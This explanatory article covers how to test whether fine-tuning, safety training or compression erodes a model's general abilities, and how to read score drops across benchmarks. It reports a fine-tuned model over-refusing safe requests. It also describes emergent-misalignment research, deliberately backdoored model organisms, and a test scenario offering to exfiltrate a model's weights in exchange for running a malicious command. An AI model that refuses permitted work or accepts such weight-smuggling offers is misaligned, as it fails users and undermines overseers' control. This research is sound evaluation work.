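# Testing whether a modified AI model has lost general abilities: choosing benchmarks and reading score drops on different scales

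## What does a capability-retention evaluation measure?

A capability-retention evaluation measures whether modifying an AI model damaged abilities that weren't meant to change. The modification might, for instance, teach the model recent news or stop it from giving dangerous medical advice. The evaluator runs the original and modified versions on the same general benchmarks (fixed sets of questions, each with a scoring rule) and compares the scores.

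In a retention test, the base model is the model before the change, the modified model is the model after it, and the retention battery is the set of benchmarks run on both. The base model here is often a finished chatbot, although much of the literature uses the term for a network that has only been pretrained.

### Ways of modifying a model

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and a vision-language model does the same with images as part of its input. A model's abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers first set during a long round of training called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W, training only B and A. In *KORE*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025)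 trained 6,759 million parameters of the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5 by full fine-tuning and 340 million, about a twentieth as many, by LoRA.

Training fewer parameters does not guarantee a smaller loss of general abilities. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains fewer parameters, on LLaVA-v1.5. After the model was trained on recent news and encyclopedia entries, its scores on twelve general benchmarks fell by an average of 25.9% under full fine-tuning and 25.7% under LoRA. In *MMKU-Bench*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to a newer model, InternVL2.5, and LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning on seven of eleven benchmarks.

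Fine-tuning methods also differ in their training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes a method that combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked model outputs, and the researchers trained a second model on the rankings to predict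 which output people would prefer. The second model's predictions served as the rewards for reinforcement learning.

Evaluators test other modifications in the same way. Knowledge editing alters particular facts through small local changes to the weights or through an attached memory. Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge, such as copyrighted text or how to build weapons. Compression stores a model's weights less precisely or deletes some of them, and it mainly aims to keep the model's existing abilities while reducing the computing resources needed to run it.

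### Catastrophic forgetting and the alignment tax

Side effects are common because a network uses many of the same weights to translate, add and recall capital cities. Training on new data moves those weights in whatever direction reduces the error on that data. Unless the data or the method includes something to preserve the old abilities, the training procedure does not detect their loss. A severe loss of this kind is usually called catastrophic forgetting. The name goes back to McCloskey and Cohen (1989), who described neural networks that abruptly lost what they had learned when they learned something new, and called this "catastrophic interference". Most authors use the term for a loss of knowledge or skill, but in *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) extend "forgetting" to any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behaviour or reliability.

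When a modification aims to make a model safer or better behaved, the resulting loss of ability is called an "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term originally had a broader meaning. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* page defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, which can include money and delay as well as lost ability, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) still counts the difficulty of implementing a safety method as part of the tax.

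Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment tax" more narrowly, to mean a loss on benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, their model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, a test of common-sense text completion, and French-to-English translation. They then mixed in training updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text. This greatly reduced the losses, and the contractors liked the outputs just as much. By 2024, "alignment tax" and "forgetting" had partly merged in meaning. *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, uses "alignment tax" simply to mean forgetting after instruction fine-tuning, which is supervised training that teaches a model to follow requests.

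*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) puts the narrow sense into a formula:

alignment tax = score of the pretrained model − score of the safety-trained model

Both scores come from the same general test suite, and the later score is subtracted from the earlier one, so a positive number is a loss. That number reflects every change to the model between the two measurements, including any ordinary instruction training. It can be small or zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but does not support assuming that safety training must reduce ability. The InstructGPT result is consistent with this, since changing the training recipe removed much of the loss.

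### Same test, different model

A capability-retention evaluation tests the original and modified models on the same questions, with the same prompts, scoring rule and settings for generating answers. These have to stay fixed because changing any of them can change the score even if the model's weights stay the same. For example, adding worked examples to the prompt may raise the score, and using a stricter rule for matching answers may lower it.

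For questions with a right answer, *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* defines the loss as the average, over all questions, of

(1 if the base model is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the modified model is right, otherwise 0)

The drop in accuracy is the number of questions that only the base model gets right (losses) minus the number that only the modified model gets right (gains), divided by the total number of questions. Because gains offset losses, a drop of 2 percentage points on 1,000 questions may come from 20 losses and no gains, or from 120 losses and 100 gains.

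Many modifications are one step in a longer sequence, so comparing the model before and after the whole sequence mixes the effects of all the steps. To isolate the effect of one step, experimenters compare the modified model with a control model that went through every step except the one being tested.

Either comparison measures whether the modification made the model worse at anything else, not whether it achieved its aim or whether the model is good in absolute terms. Fu and colleagues trained InternVL2.5 on facts that appeared in Wikipedia between February and November 2025, and counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer. Before training, the model answered 5.0% of the questions about these facts correctly. Full fine-tuning raised this to 17.4% but lowered the model's scores on all eleven general benchmarks. WISE, a knowledge-editing method, left most of the general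 scores within a point of where they had been, but the model answered only 6.5% of the new questions correctly. Someone who looked only at the general benchmarks would choose WISE, even though the model had learned almost nothing.

Neither result means that the model performs well. After full fine-tuning, it still got more than four in five questions wrong about the facts it had just been trained on. InternVL2.5 kept all of its ability on MathVision, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, but that ability was poor, with a score of 27.3 out of 100 before modification and 27.4 after WISE.

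### Why safety researchers need the measurement

Suppose a safety treatment halves the rate at which a model misbehaves. The treatment may have changed the model's inclinations, as the researchers intended. It may also have damaged the model so badly that it can no longer carry out the misbehaviour, or no longer writes coherently enough for a grader to recognise harmful advice. The misbehaviour rate falls in every case, so researchers report capability scores next to the safety result as a control.

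A recent example concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful material in a few narrow areas can make it misbehave much more widely. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to contain this effect in Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they added a midtraining stage that used synthetic documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in a context marked by an invented token and normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, with the token in the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), and tested it without the token. On new questions of the same kind, its rate of misaligned answers was 0.21, against 0.49 for a matched model without the special midtraining. On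 six tests of broader misbehaviour, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41 respectively.

Lost ability could in principle produce such a gap. In one of the six tests, the model plays a customer-service agent and receives a message in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The sender offers to smuggle out the model's weights if it runs a malicious database command. A model that can no longer read the cipher cannot knowingly accept, so it would pass for reasons unrelated to good conduct. Hardly any model, treated or untreated, ran the command, and O'Brien and colleagues call this test essentially uninformative. Lost ability can also make a model's conduct look worse, because a grader may mistake rambling responses for malicious ones. For this reason, their grader in another of the tests had separate labels for incoherent and off-topic responses.

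As a control, O'Brien and colleagues ran every model on eight benchmarks and averaged the scores into a single capability score. The benchmarks were: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (primary-school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions that a program can check), CUTE (spelling and handling single characters), PIQA (physical common sense) and PopQA (facts about people, places and works). On most of them, the treated and untreated models scored within a narrow band. They conclude only that a catastrophic loss of ability is not an obvious explanation for the lower misalignment.

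The check suggests a collapse is unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a small or narrow loss, since an eight-point drop on one benchmark lowers the mean of all eight by only one point. The paper also reports the eight scores separately, and these are more useful than the mean for detecting such losses.

Damage also matters when researchers build a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a hidden bad habit so that they can test whether their inspection tools find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tabulated what eleven earlier works had measured. All eleven reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four reported a test of general knowledge, and none reported fully on general chat ability. Wang and colleagues then re-examined 19 organisms from one published collection with the logit lens, a tool that converts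 a model's intermediate states into word predictions. The tool recovered the planted habit better in organisms with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Nineteen small models are too few to settle whether the damage itself hid the habit, but the result is a reason to doubt that findings about an inspection tool tested on a damaged model apply to healthy ones.

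### Six hundred points and one and a half

Scores differ in kind, although so far "loss" has meant any lower score. Fu and colleagues report these two results for InternVL2.5 before and after the full fine-tuning on new Wikipedia facts.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 1,688.2 | 1,090.6 | −597.6 |
| MMMU | 53.6 | 52.1 | −1.5 |

MME adds up points from yes/no subtasks about images, so its scores reach four digits. MMMU is a set of college-level questions with images, and its score is the percentage of correct answers.

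The drops on MME (600 points) and MMMU (1.5 points) can't be compared directly because the benchmarks use different units, so the roughly 400-fold ratio between them is meaningless. Dividing each drop by its starting score gives losses of 35.4% and 2.8%, but these percentages aren't directly comparable either. A model that guesses, or answers "yes" to everything, also scores points, and not necessarily the same share of the full mark on each benchmark. The MMMU drop may not be a real loss, since it might have disappeared with another sample of questions or a second run. The MME drop is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model sees any worse. A model that writes a paragraph instead of a plain yes or no can fail the same questions as one that can no longer make out the picture.

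## Which families of benchmark should be paired for a language model?

A retention battery can reveal losses only in the abilities it tests. Thede and colleagues further trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on legal data. Relative to its earlier scores, the model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, which tests exam knowledge, and 0.7% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but its score on multilingual questions fell by 16.4%. An evaluator who ran only the first two tests would have reported no damage.

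Some hidden losses are much larger. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-4B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Its medical accuracy rose, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. In all, they fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested the 14 resulting models on nine general benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least three percentage points, 30 fell by at least that much, and 41 changed by less. Thirteen of the 14 models got worse on at least one benchmark. Because gains outnumbered losses, averaging the nine benchmarks would have hidden much of the damage.

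### How CapTrack tests for losses

Thede and colleagues published CapTrack in March 2026 to look for such losses systematically. It combines 28 existing benchmarks, some of them adapted, and computes 52 metrics in three groups called CAN, WILL and HOW.

CAN covers what a model can do when given a good prompt. It includes factual knowledge, mathematics, code, multi-step reasoning, use of a supplied text, and avoidance of unsupported claims. It also includes robustness, meaning whether the model still succeeds when a question is reworded, comes from a less familiar area, or is in another language. To test rewording, Thede and colleagues had another model paraphrase questions from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K and gave every tested model the same paraphrases.

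WILL covers what a model does by default: whether it answers or refuses, how much of the relevant information it includes, and how long and heavily formatted its replies are. HOW covers carrying out instructions, such as producing valid JSON (a structured text format that programs can read), calling software tools, keeping commitments made earlier in a conversation, finding information in long documents and citing sources. The same question can serve two groups. For example, a GSM8K problem tests arithmetic under CAN, and it tests format under HOW if the prompt also demands JSON output. An evaluator can then distinguish a model that can't do the arithmetic from one that breaks the format.

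The paper reports that the suite has about 19,300 samples, but the benchmarks it lists add up to 14,541. The reworded and JSON-wrapped copies of some questions could account for most of the difference.

Thede and colleagues applied CapTrack to seven chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each on legal or medical material in three ways: instruction fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, preference optimisation on 126,000 examples, or both in that order. Half of the instruction examples were general, to protect existing abilities. They then evaluated every trained model three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. Because they repeated only the evaluation, the results don't show how much the losses would vary if the training were repeated.

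CapTrack reports all results as relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 45 points counts as −10%. It labels falls of 1–5% minor, 5–10% moderate, 10–20% major and anything larger catastrophic.

### Where the losses appeared

Instruction fine-tuning did far more damage than preference optimisation. In the main experiments it also used a learning rate five times as high, which could have caused the difference by itself. Thede and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with the same learning rate, batch size, amount of data and mix of subjects. Instruction fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.66% on average, compared with about 2.5% for preference optimisation.

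The training objectives may explain this. The instruction fine-tuning objective does not depend on how the model behaved before. The preference method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the probability the model gives each response with the probability a frozen copy of the base model gives it. Thede and colleagues think this comparison probably keeps the model closer to its starting point. Applying DPO after instruction fine-tuning also recovered part of what the model had lost in fine-tuning.

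The damage varied greatly between model families. These are the relative changes after instruction fine-tuning on legal data, averaged over the sizes in each family:

| Property | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting such as bullets and tables | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |
| Share of the key information included | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
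| Instruction following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |

On knowledge and skills, Llama lost 4.3% and Gemma lost 11.3%, mainly in mathematics and code. Llama's multilingual scores fell by as much as 29.4%, and even preference optimisation lowered scores by about 9% for some families, while Gemma's multilingual scores barely changed. Scores on long-document tests were largely stable. Larger models did not consistently lose less than smaller ones, although smaller models lost more of their ability to cite the right source.

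These tests are still useful when the training data is broad. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal data with an equal amount of Tulu 3, a general-purpose collection of instructions and preferences. Some losses shrank and others grew, with no consistent advantage for the general data.

They also compared the results for each group with a flat average over all benchmarks. Models with an average change near zero often had substantial losses within a group. Using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction, they found a significant difference between the group results and the flat averages (p < 0.01). This supports reporting results by group, but it doesn't show that CAN, WILL and HOW are the best groups, because any grouping that put the worst-affected benchmarks together could also produce a significant difference.

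### Are shorter answers a loss?

Some of the largest falls in CapTrack are in the length and formatting of replies. One can object that these are changes of style, not losses of ability, since a lawyer may prefer three sentences to a page of bullet points. The objection is stronger because CapTrack labels a 39.3% fall in the length of Gemma's replies catastrophic, as it would the same fall in accuracy.

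Thede and colleagues accept much of this. They reply that a change in default behaviour can be good, bad or neutral depending on the use. Concise, uniform answers, for example, may suit some fields. They intend CapTrack to expose such changes so that the people deploying the model can judge them. They add that many models change a lot under WILL but keep stable scores under CAN, which suggests that the underlying abilities are intact.

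This is a good reason to measure style, but a weaker reason to call the result forgetting, which the paper defines as harmful drift. In one refusal test, for example, Thede and colleagues cut the last 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) from long prompts that ended in a question, which removed the question. They then measured how often the model tried to respond and how often it refused. Gemma's score fell by 54.9% after instruction fine-tuning, but declining to answer a prompt with no question may be sensible.

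Shorter answers can still harm readers by leaving out facts they need. The share of key information in Llama's and Gemma's replies fell along with their length. Brevity can also affect correctness when a model has to write out its working. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to reply with a single random number drawn from a specified distribution. The clearest side effect was a lower score on GSM8K. They suggest, as a plausible mechanism, that training on short, direct answers may have shortened the models' reasoning.

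Length and formatting are worth reporting next to accuracy, without averaging the three into one score. A shorter answer should count as a loss if it is less correct or less complete, or if the evaluator decided beforehand that length mattered for the intended use.

### Abilities and answer formats to cover

A general text battery should include knowledge, reasoning, code, instruction following, other languages and long documents, because a model can lose one of these abilities while keeping others. The case for including long documents is the weakest, because CapTrack found little loss there. One long-document test is probably enough unless the modification changes how the model handles long inputs.

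A test of refusals on harmful requests should be paired with one on safe requests that merely sound dangerous. When Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, its refusal rate rose from 97% to 100% on harmful requests and from 2.8% to 15.6% on the safe ones. The first increase looks like an improvement in safety, and only the second shows that the model had become less useful.

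Perplexity can't replace a varied set of benchmarks, because a model can get better at predicting ordinary text while getting worse at answering questions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts such text, so lower is better, and testing it requires no questions or answer key. Baldelli and colleagues found that one of their two training methods preserved or improved perplexity for 11 of 12 models but lowered scores on a combined set of benchmarks for nine of the 12. For GPT-OSS-20B, perplexity improved from 103.7 to 100.0 while the benchmark score fell from 0.463 to 0.332.

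The battery should also mix answer formats. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, ran 15 general benchmarks on models they had fine-tuned for narrow tasks. In 12 of the benchmarks the model writes nothing. The evaluator computes how probable the model finds each of the supplied answers and picks the highest-scoring one. In the other three, the model has to write a mathematical solution or a computer program. The averages for Qwen2.5-7B, calculated from the paper's individual scores, are:

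| Model | 12 tests with supplied answers | 3 tests with written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| After learning to classify contract clauses | 61.3 | 18.1 |
| After learning to classify voice-assistant commands | 57.6 | 0.6 |

An evaluator who used only questions with supplied answers would have reported a modest loss, even though the second fine-tuned model had almost stopped producing correct solutions and programs. Scores for choosing an answer can therefore fall much less than scores for producing one, especially after training on short labels. We can't tell from these scores whether the model had lost the skill or only the habit of writing out an answer.

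Multiple-choice tests take little compute and cover many subjects. Exact-answer tests such as GSM8K require the model to reach a result without seeing any options. Rule-checked tests cover instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, and code benchmarks run the model's program against prepared tests. Open conversation usually has no answer key, so evaluators use another language model as a judge.

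Judges add errors. Thede and colleagues used a judge for 14 of their 52 metrics and limited it to narrow decisions, such as whether a source supports a single claim. When they repeated the scoring with different judges, the relative changes had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across judges. This variation is small compared with a 15% fall, but it makes a 1% fall hard to interpret.

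### Starting scores

A benchmark is most useful when the base model scores well above chance and well below full marks. Tang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so random guessing gets about half the questions right. The model scored 51.1% before fine-tuning, and 50.0%, 49.8% and 53.1% after fine-tuning on three different tasks. These stable scores are no evidence that the ability survived, because the model showed almost none of it at the start.

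Tests on which a model already scores near 100% have a different weakness. They may miss mild damage that harder questions would expose, because the model can still answer the easy ones correctly. A severe loss can still show up, as it did when the same Llama model's score on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 95.6% to 69.0% after training on contract clauses.

The evaluator should run the base model first and use its scores to choose how difficult the benchmarks should be. GSM8K may suit a weak model, and a set of competition problems may suit a strong one. The evaluator has to make this choice before anyone sees the modified model's results, since otherwise it would be easy to keep only the tests that make the modification look harmless.

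### Tests near to the training data, and tests too near

Tests far from the training subject are necessary because training can harm unrelated abilities. Medical training damaged arithmetic in Abro and Tahir's experiment, and legal training damaged multilingual performance in CapTrack.

Tests on the subject of the training are just as necessary, because training on a subject doesn't guarantee better answers in it. After instruction fine-tuning on medical data, Llama-3.1-8B lost 33.8% of its score on a test of classifying health advice, although most of the other models improved. Thede and colleagues also had a judge compare answers to patients' questions from the original and fine-tuned versions of each model, without knowing which version wrote which answer. The judge preferred the fine-tuned version's answers in only 8.9% to 42.2% of cases, depending on the model.

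If a test is too close to the training data, however, practice on similar questions can raise the score and mask a loss. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and checked general ability with GSM8K, IFEval and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. For models trained on mathematics, they marked the GSM8K result and left it out of comparisons between training subjects. They did the same with ARC-Challenge for models trained on science, which left the remaining tests comparable.

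Domingues and colleagues applied a finer version of the rule to their misalignment questions. They assigned each question to one of 15 subjects and removed the questions whose subject matched that of the fine-tuning data. If fewer than 100 questions remained for a type of behaviour, they dropped that result. The same method would work for a broad knowledge test such as MMLU. After fine-tuning a model on medical data, an evaluator could report the medical questions separately and use the rest to look for unintended losses.

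Overlap can also enter when researchers try to repair a damaged model. Tang and colleagues trained their repairs on labelled examples for the same 15 benchmarks they used for evaluation, though the test questions were separate. On ARC-Challenge, the repaired version of their contract-classification model scored 65.4%, compared with 51.4% for the original model before any fine-tuning. Restoring lost ability wouldn't obviously raise the score above the original. Some of the gain probably came from learning the benchmark's type of question, so we can't tell from the score how much of the old ability returned.

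Test questions may also have appeared in the pretraining data. Both versions of the model had the same pretraining, so this doesn't automatically favour either one. But a drop in score may then mean that the modified model has lost memorised answers while keeping the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Near-duplicates and small subsets

Adding benchmarks doesn't always add coverage. Tang and colleagues' 15 tests include three multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and SciQ) and five common-sense tests (HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande, COPA and SocialIQA). A plain average gives these eight tests more than half the weight, while the three tests with written answers get a fifth. After the contract training, scores on written answers fell by 35 points on average, but the average over all 15 tests fell by 10.6 points.

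Evaluators can find redundant tests by checking whether their scores change together when someone modifies a model. Even if strong models do well on both tests and weak models do badly on both, a modification can damage the ability one test measures without damaging the other.

Thede and colleagues calculated correlations between such changes for the different abilities in CapTrack. A correlation of 0 means that two changes have no consistent relation, while 1 or −1 means that they move exactly together or in exactly opposite directions. Ignoring the sign, 67% of the pairs had a correlation below 0.3, only 5% were highly correlated, and the median was 0.21. Length, formatting and keeping commitments over several turns formed one of the few clusters of abilities whose scores tended to change together. Thede and colleagues attribute this cluster to a shared change in response style, which suggests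 that style may affect some of the scores under HOW as well.

The low correlations are evidence that most of the tests add information, but they probably overstate how much, because random error also lowers correlations, particularly when the true changes are small. The main experiments include only 42 combinations of model, subject and training method, many of which share a model.

Another way to save effort is to use fewer questions from each benchmark. Thede and colleagues used the selection method Scales++ to cut MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to 1,000 and the graduate-level test SuperGPQA from 26,500 to 500. Baldelli and colleagues used even fewer. They took the 100-question versions of MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande and GSM8K from tinyBenchmarks, for a total of 500 questions.

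The score they report combines the accuracy on those questions with an estimate based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In a simple form of the theory, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. If we have estimated a and b for every question from many models' earlier results, we can estimate θ for a new model from its answers to 100 of the questions. The formula then predicts how the model would do on the others.

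Estimating a full benchmark score from a small sample works well if models that do equally well on the sample also tend to do equally well on the rest. A modified model may break that pattern. For example, fine-tuning might destroy a model's knowledge of chemistry and leave its other abilities intact. A small sample may contain only a few chemistry questions, so an estimate based on how ordinary models behave could miss the loss. Small subsets are therefore better suited to screening many versions of a model during development. For a version that will be released or published, the evaluator should run the full benchmarks if the budget allows.

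### Batteries in recent studies

Recent studies differ widely in what they check. The table lists only their tests of general ability, not their separate measurements of safety or of the trained behaviour.

| Study | Tests | Answer formats | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domingues and colleagues | ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, IFEval | Multiple choice, exact number, rule-checked | Code, other languages, long documents, open conversation |
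| Wang and colleagues | MMLU, MT-Bench, plus questions from the model's special field where relevant | Multiple choice, judge-graded | Strict instruction following, other languages, long documents, most mathematics and code |
| Abro and Tahir | MMLU, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, IFEval, Math-500, MNLI, HellaSwag | Supplied options, exact answers, rule-checked | Code, other languages, long documents, open conversation |
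| Tang and colleagues | 12 tests with supplied answers; MATH, HumanEval and MBPP | Supplied options, exact answers, program tests | Instruction following, other languages, long documents, open conversation |
| Baldelli and colleagues | 100-question versions of five benchmarks | Multiple choice, exact number | Code, instruction following, other languages, long documents, narrow losses |
| Thede and colleagues | 28 benchmarks | All of the above, including judges | Narrow losses in benchmarks cut to small subsets |

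Domingues and colleagues' three tests take little compute, need no judge and cover three different formats, but they can miss a loss of coherence. Averaged over the 13 fine-tuning datasets, Qwen3-8B's general-ability score rose by one percentage point, while the share of its answers that judges found coherent fell by 26.5 points. The researchers found this fall only because they measured coherence separately. They also flag a result as possibly confounded when misalignment rises and the average of the three tests falls by more than five points. That average can hide a large fall on a single test, so the separate scores, which they also report, are essential.

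Wang and colleagues chose their pair to check that a model organism still resembles a usable chatbot. MMLU tests knowledge, and MT-Bench uses a judge to grade replies in 80 short conversations. MT-Bench matters for models like those in the published collection Pando, which learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no". Those models kept only 85.7% of the original MT-Bench score, and one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. A multiple-choice test that needs only one letter could not have revealed these failures. The study also uses GSM8K, but only to compare how the models write out their reasoning on questions that both versions answered correctly, so it doesn't measure whether the models got worse at arithmetic.

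Abro and Tahir's nine tests are better for finding losses in reasoning, and Tang and colleagues' fifteen for finding losses in coding. Neither set would have revealed the multilingual loss in the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

An evaluator with limited resources could start with the three tests used by Domingues and colleagues and add a code benchmark, a long-document test, a set of open conversations and MGSM, which contains GSM8K problems translated into other languages. MGSM is a useful exception to the advice against near-duplicates. Since the mathematics is the same, a model whose score holds on GSM8K but drops on MGSM has probably lost some ability to work in the other languages, and its arithmetic is likely intact.

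## What has to be added when the model also takes images?

A vision-language model contains a language model, so it needs the same text tests as any other chatbot. Its retention battery also has to test what the model can recognize in an image and how well it reasons about the contents.

### How a vision-language model is built

*Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard design with three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A connector, sometimes just a single layer of weights, converts these vectors into the form the language model takes words in. The language model then processes the converted picture and the question together and writes an answer. Tu and colleagues followed the training recipe of LLaVA, an early open model of this kind. They took an existing encoder and language model, trained only the connector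 on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the connector and language model together on 80,000 questions and instructions about images.

A modification can damage one part without affecting the others. If the encoder loses fine detail, the later parts can't recover it, but the model can still answer questions without pictures. A damaged connector has a similar effect. Damage to the language model can lower scores both with and without pictures. Some developers freeze the encoder during fine-tuning, so any loss of perception must come from the connector or the language model.

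An evaluator has to test the complete system as well as the language model inside it, because the parts have to work together. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) reports that the language models Llama 3 and Mistral lost accuracy on most text datasets after visual training, especially on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. Putting the original language-model weights back into the trained systems considerably reduced accuracy on visual datasets.

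A wrong answer about a picture doesn't show whether the model misread the picture or reasoned badly about it. A model that gives the wrong difference between two bars in a chart may have misread the labels, or read them correctly and subtracted badly. Simple perception questions help check the reading, and text-only arithmetic questions help check the subtraction.

### What the main image benchmarks test

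These twelve benchmarks cover most of the abilities that evaluators check.

| Ability | Benchmark | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | MME | Yes/no questions in 14 subtasks, such as counting and position; a few subtasks test reasoning |
| Broad visual understanding | MMBench | Over 3,000 multiple-choice questions on 20 abilities, in English and Chinese |
| Reading text in images | OCRBench | Printed and handwritten text, documents, formulas |
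| Reading text in images | SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 2,300 multiple-choice questions on charts, maps and web pages |
| Subject knowledge | ScienceQA | School science |
| Subject knowledge | MMMU | College-level questions in 30 subjects |
| Mathematics | MathVista | 6,141 problems with figures, drawn mostly from older datasets |
| Mathematics | MathVision | 3,040 competition problems |
| Hallucination | POPE | Whether a named object is in the picture |
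| Hallucination | HallusionBench | 1,129 questions about 346 images, many of them misleading |
| Instruction following | MIA-Bench | 400 images, each with a prompt that sets several requirements |
| Multi-turn dialogue | MMDU | Conversations about several images |

MME and POPE come closest to isolating perception, because a question such as "Is there a snowboard in the image?" takes hardly any reasoning. POPE tests for one error, claiming to see objects that aren't there. HallusionBench is harder and includes visual illusions and questions that a model will get wrong if it ignores the picture and answers from what is usually true.

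MMMU, MathVista and MathVision test perception together with knowledge and reasoning. They are closer to real use than yes/no questions, but a drop in their scores has more possible causes. MIA-Bench and MMDU test whether the model can still write a longer reply that meets the user's requirements. Both need another language model to judge the replies.

The ability to read text in images needs its own test because an average score can hide a decline in it. Chen, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Advancing Multimodal Large Language Models in Perception Ability Lens*, tracked six perception abilities while training a model of the LLaVA-OneVision type. Between step 10,000 and the end of training, the model's score for reading text fell from 78.8 to 72.4. The average across all six abilities fell only from 63.0 to 62.9 because counting and the understanding of charts and diagrams improved.

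### One model on twelve benchmarks

*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* uses all twelve benchmarks to test one modification. The researchers built a dataset, MMEVOKE, from 9,422 CNN news stories and new Wikipedia entries, all from 2024 or later. Each training example contains a picture, a request for information about it and a short summary of the new facts. They trained LLaVA-v1.5, a model from 2023, on these examples by full fine-tuning and, separately, by LoRA. They grouped the twelve benchmarks into seven dimensions and averaged the relative losses within each.

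| Dimension | Loss after full fine-tuning | Loss after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 61.9% | 55.3% |
| Multi-turn dialogue | 50.6% | 48.1% |
| Hallucination | 36.0% | 37.3% |
| Comprehensive (MME and MMBench) | 33.4% | 25.2% |
| Reading text in images | 13.9% | 19.3% |
| Subject knowledge | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| Mathematics | 6.2% | 5.8% |

The order is the same for both training methods. The paper attributes the two largest losses to the training data, which contained no complex instructions and no conversations of more than one turn. This is plausible, since training changed the model's weights without any examples of either. The losses are also connected, because a model that doesn't follow instructions will fail many questions on the other benchmarks by answering in the wrong format.

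The loss in mathematics may look mild mainly because LLaVA-v1.5 was bad at it to begin with, so its scores had little room to fall. Under full fine-tuning, they fell from 25.5 to 24.7 on MathVista and from 13.2 to 11.9 on MathVision. But a low starting score doesn't always prevent a large relative loss, since the model's score on HallusionBench fell from 21.8 to 9.3.

The middle of the ranking depends heavily on which benchmarks represent each ability. After LoRA training, scores fell by 14.9% on POPE and 59.7% on HallusionBench. Hallucination would have ranked sixth out of seven if the researchers had used only POPE, and first, ahead of instruction following, if they had used only HallusionBench. The ranking is therefore better evidence about these tests than about hallucination in general.

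The ranking can also change with the training method. MoELoRA, a variant of LoRA that divides the new weights among several small modules, reduced the loss in instruction following to only 2.1%. But the score on OCRBench fell by 34.7%, about twice as much as under ordinary LoRA. SEED-Bench-2-Plus, the other test of reading, fell by only 1.9%. An evaluator who had used the ranking above to drop the tests with small losses would have missed MoELoRA's largest loss.

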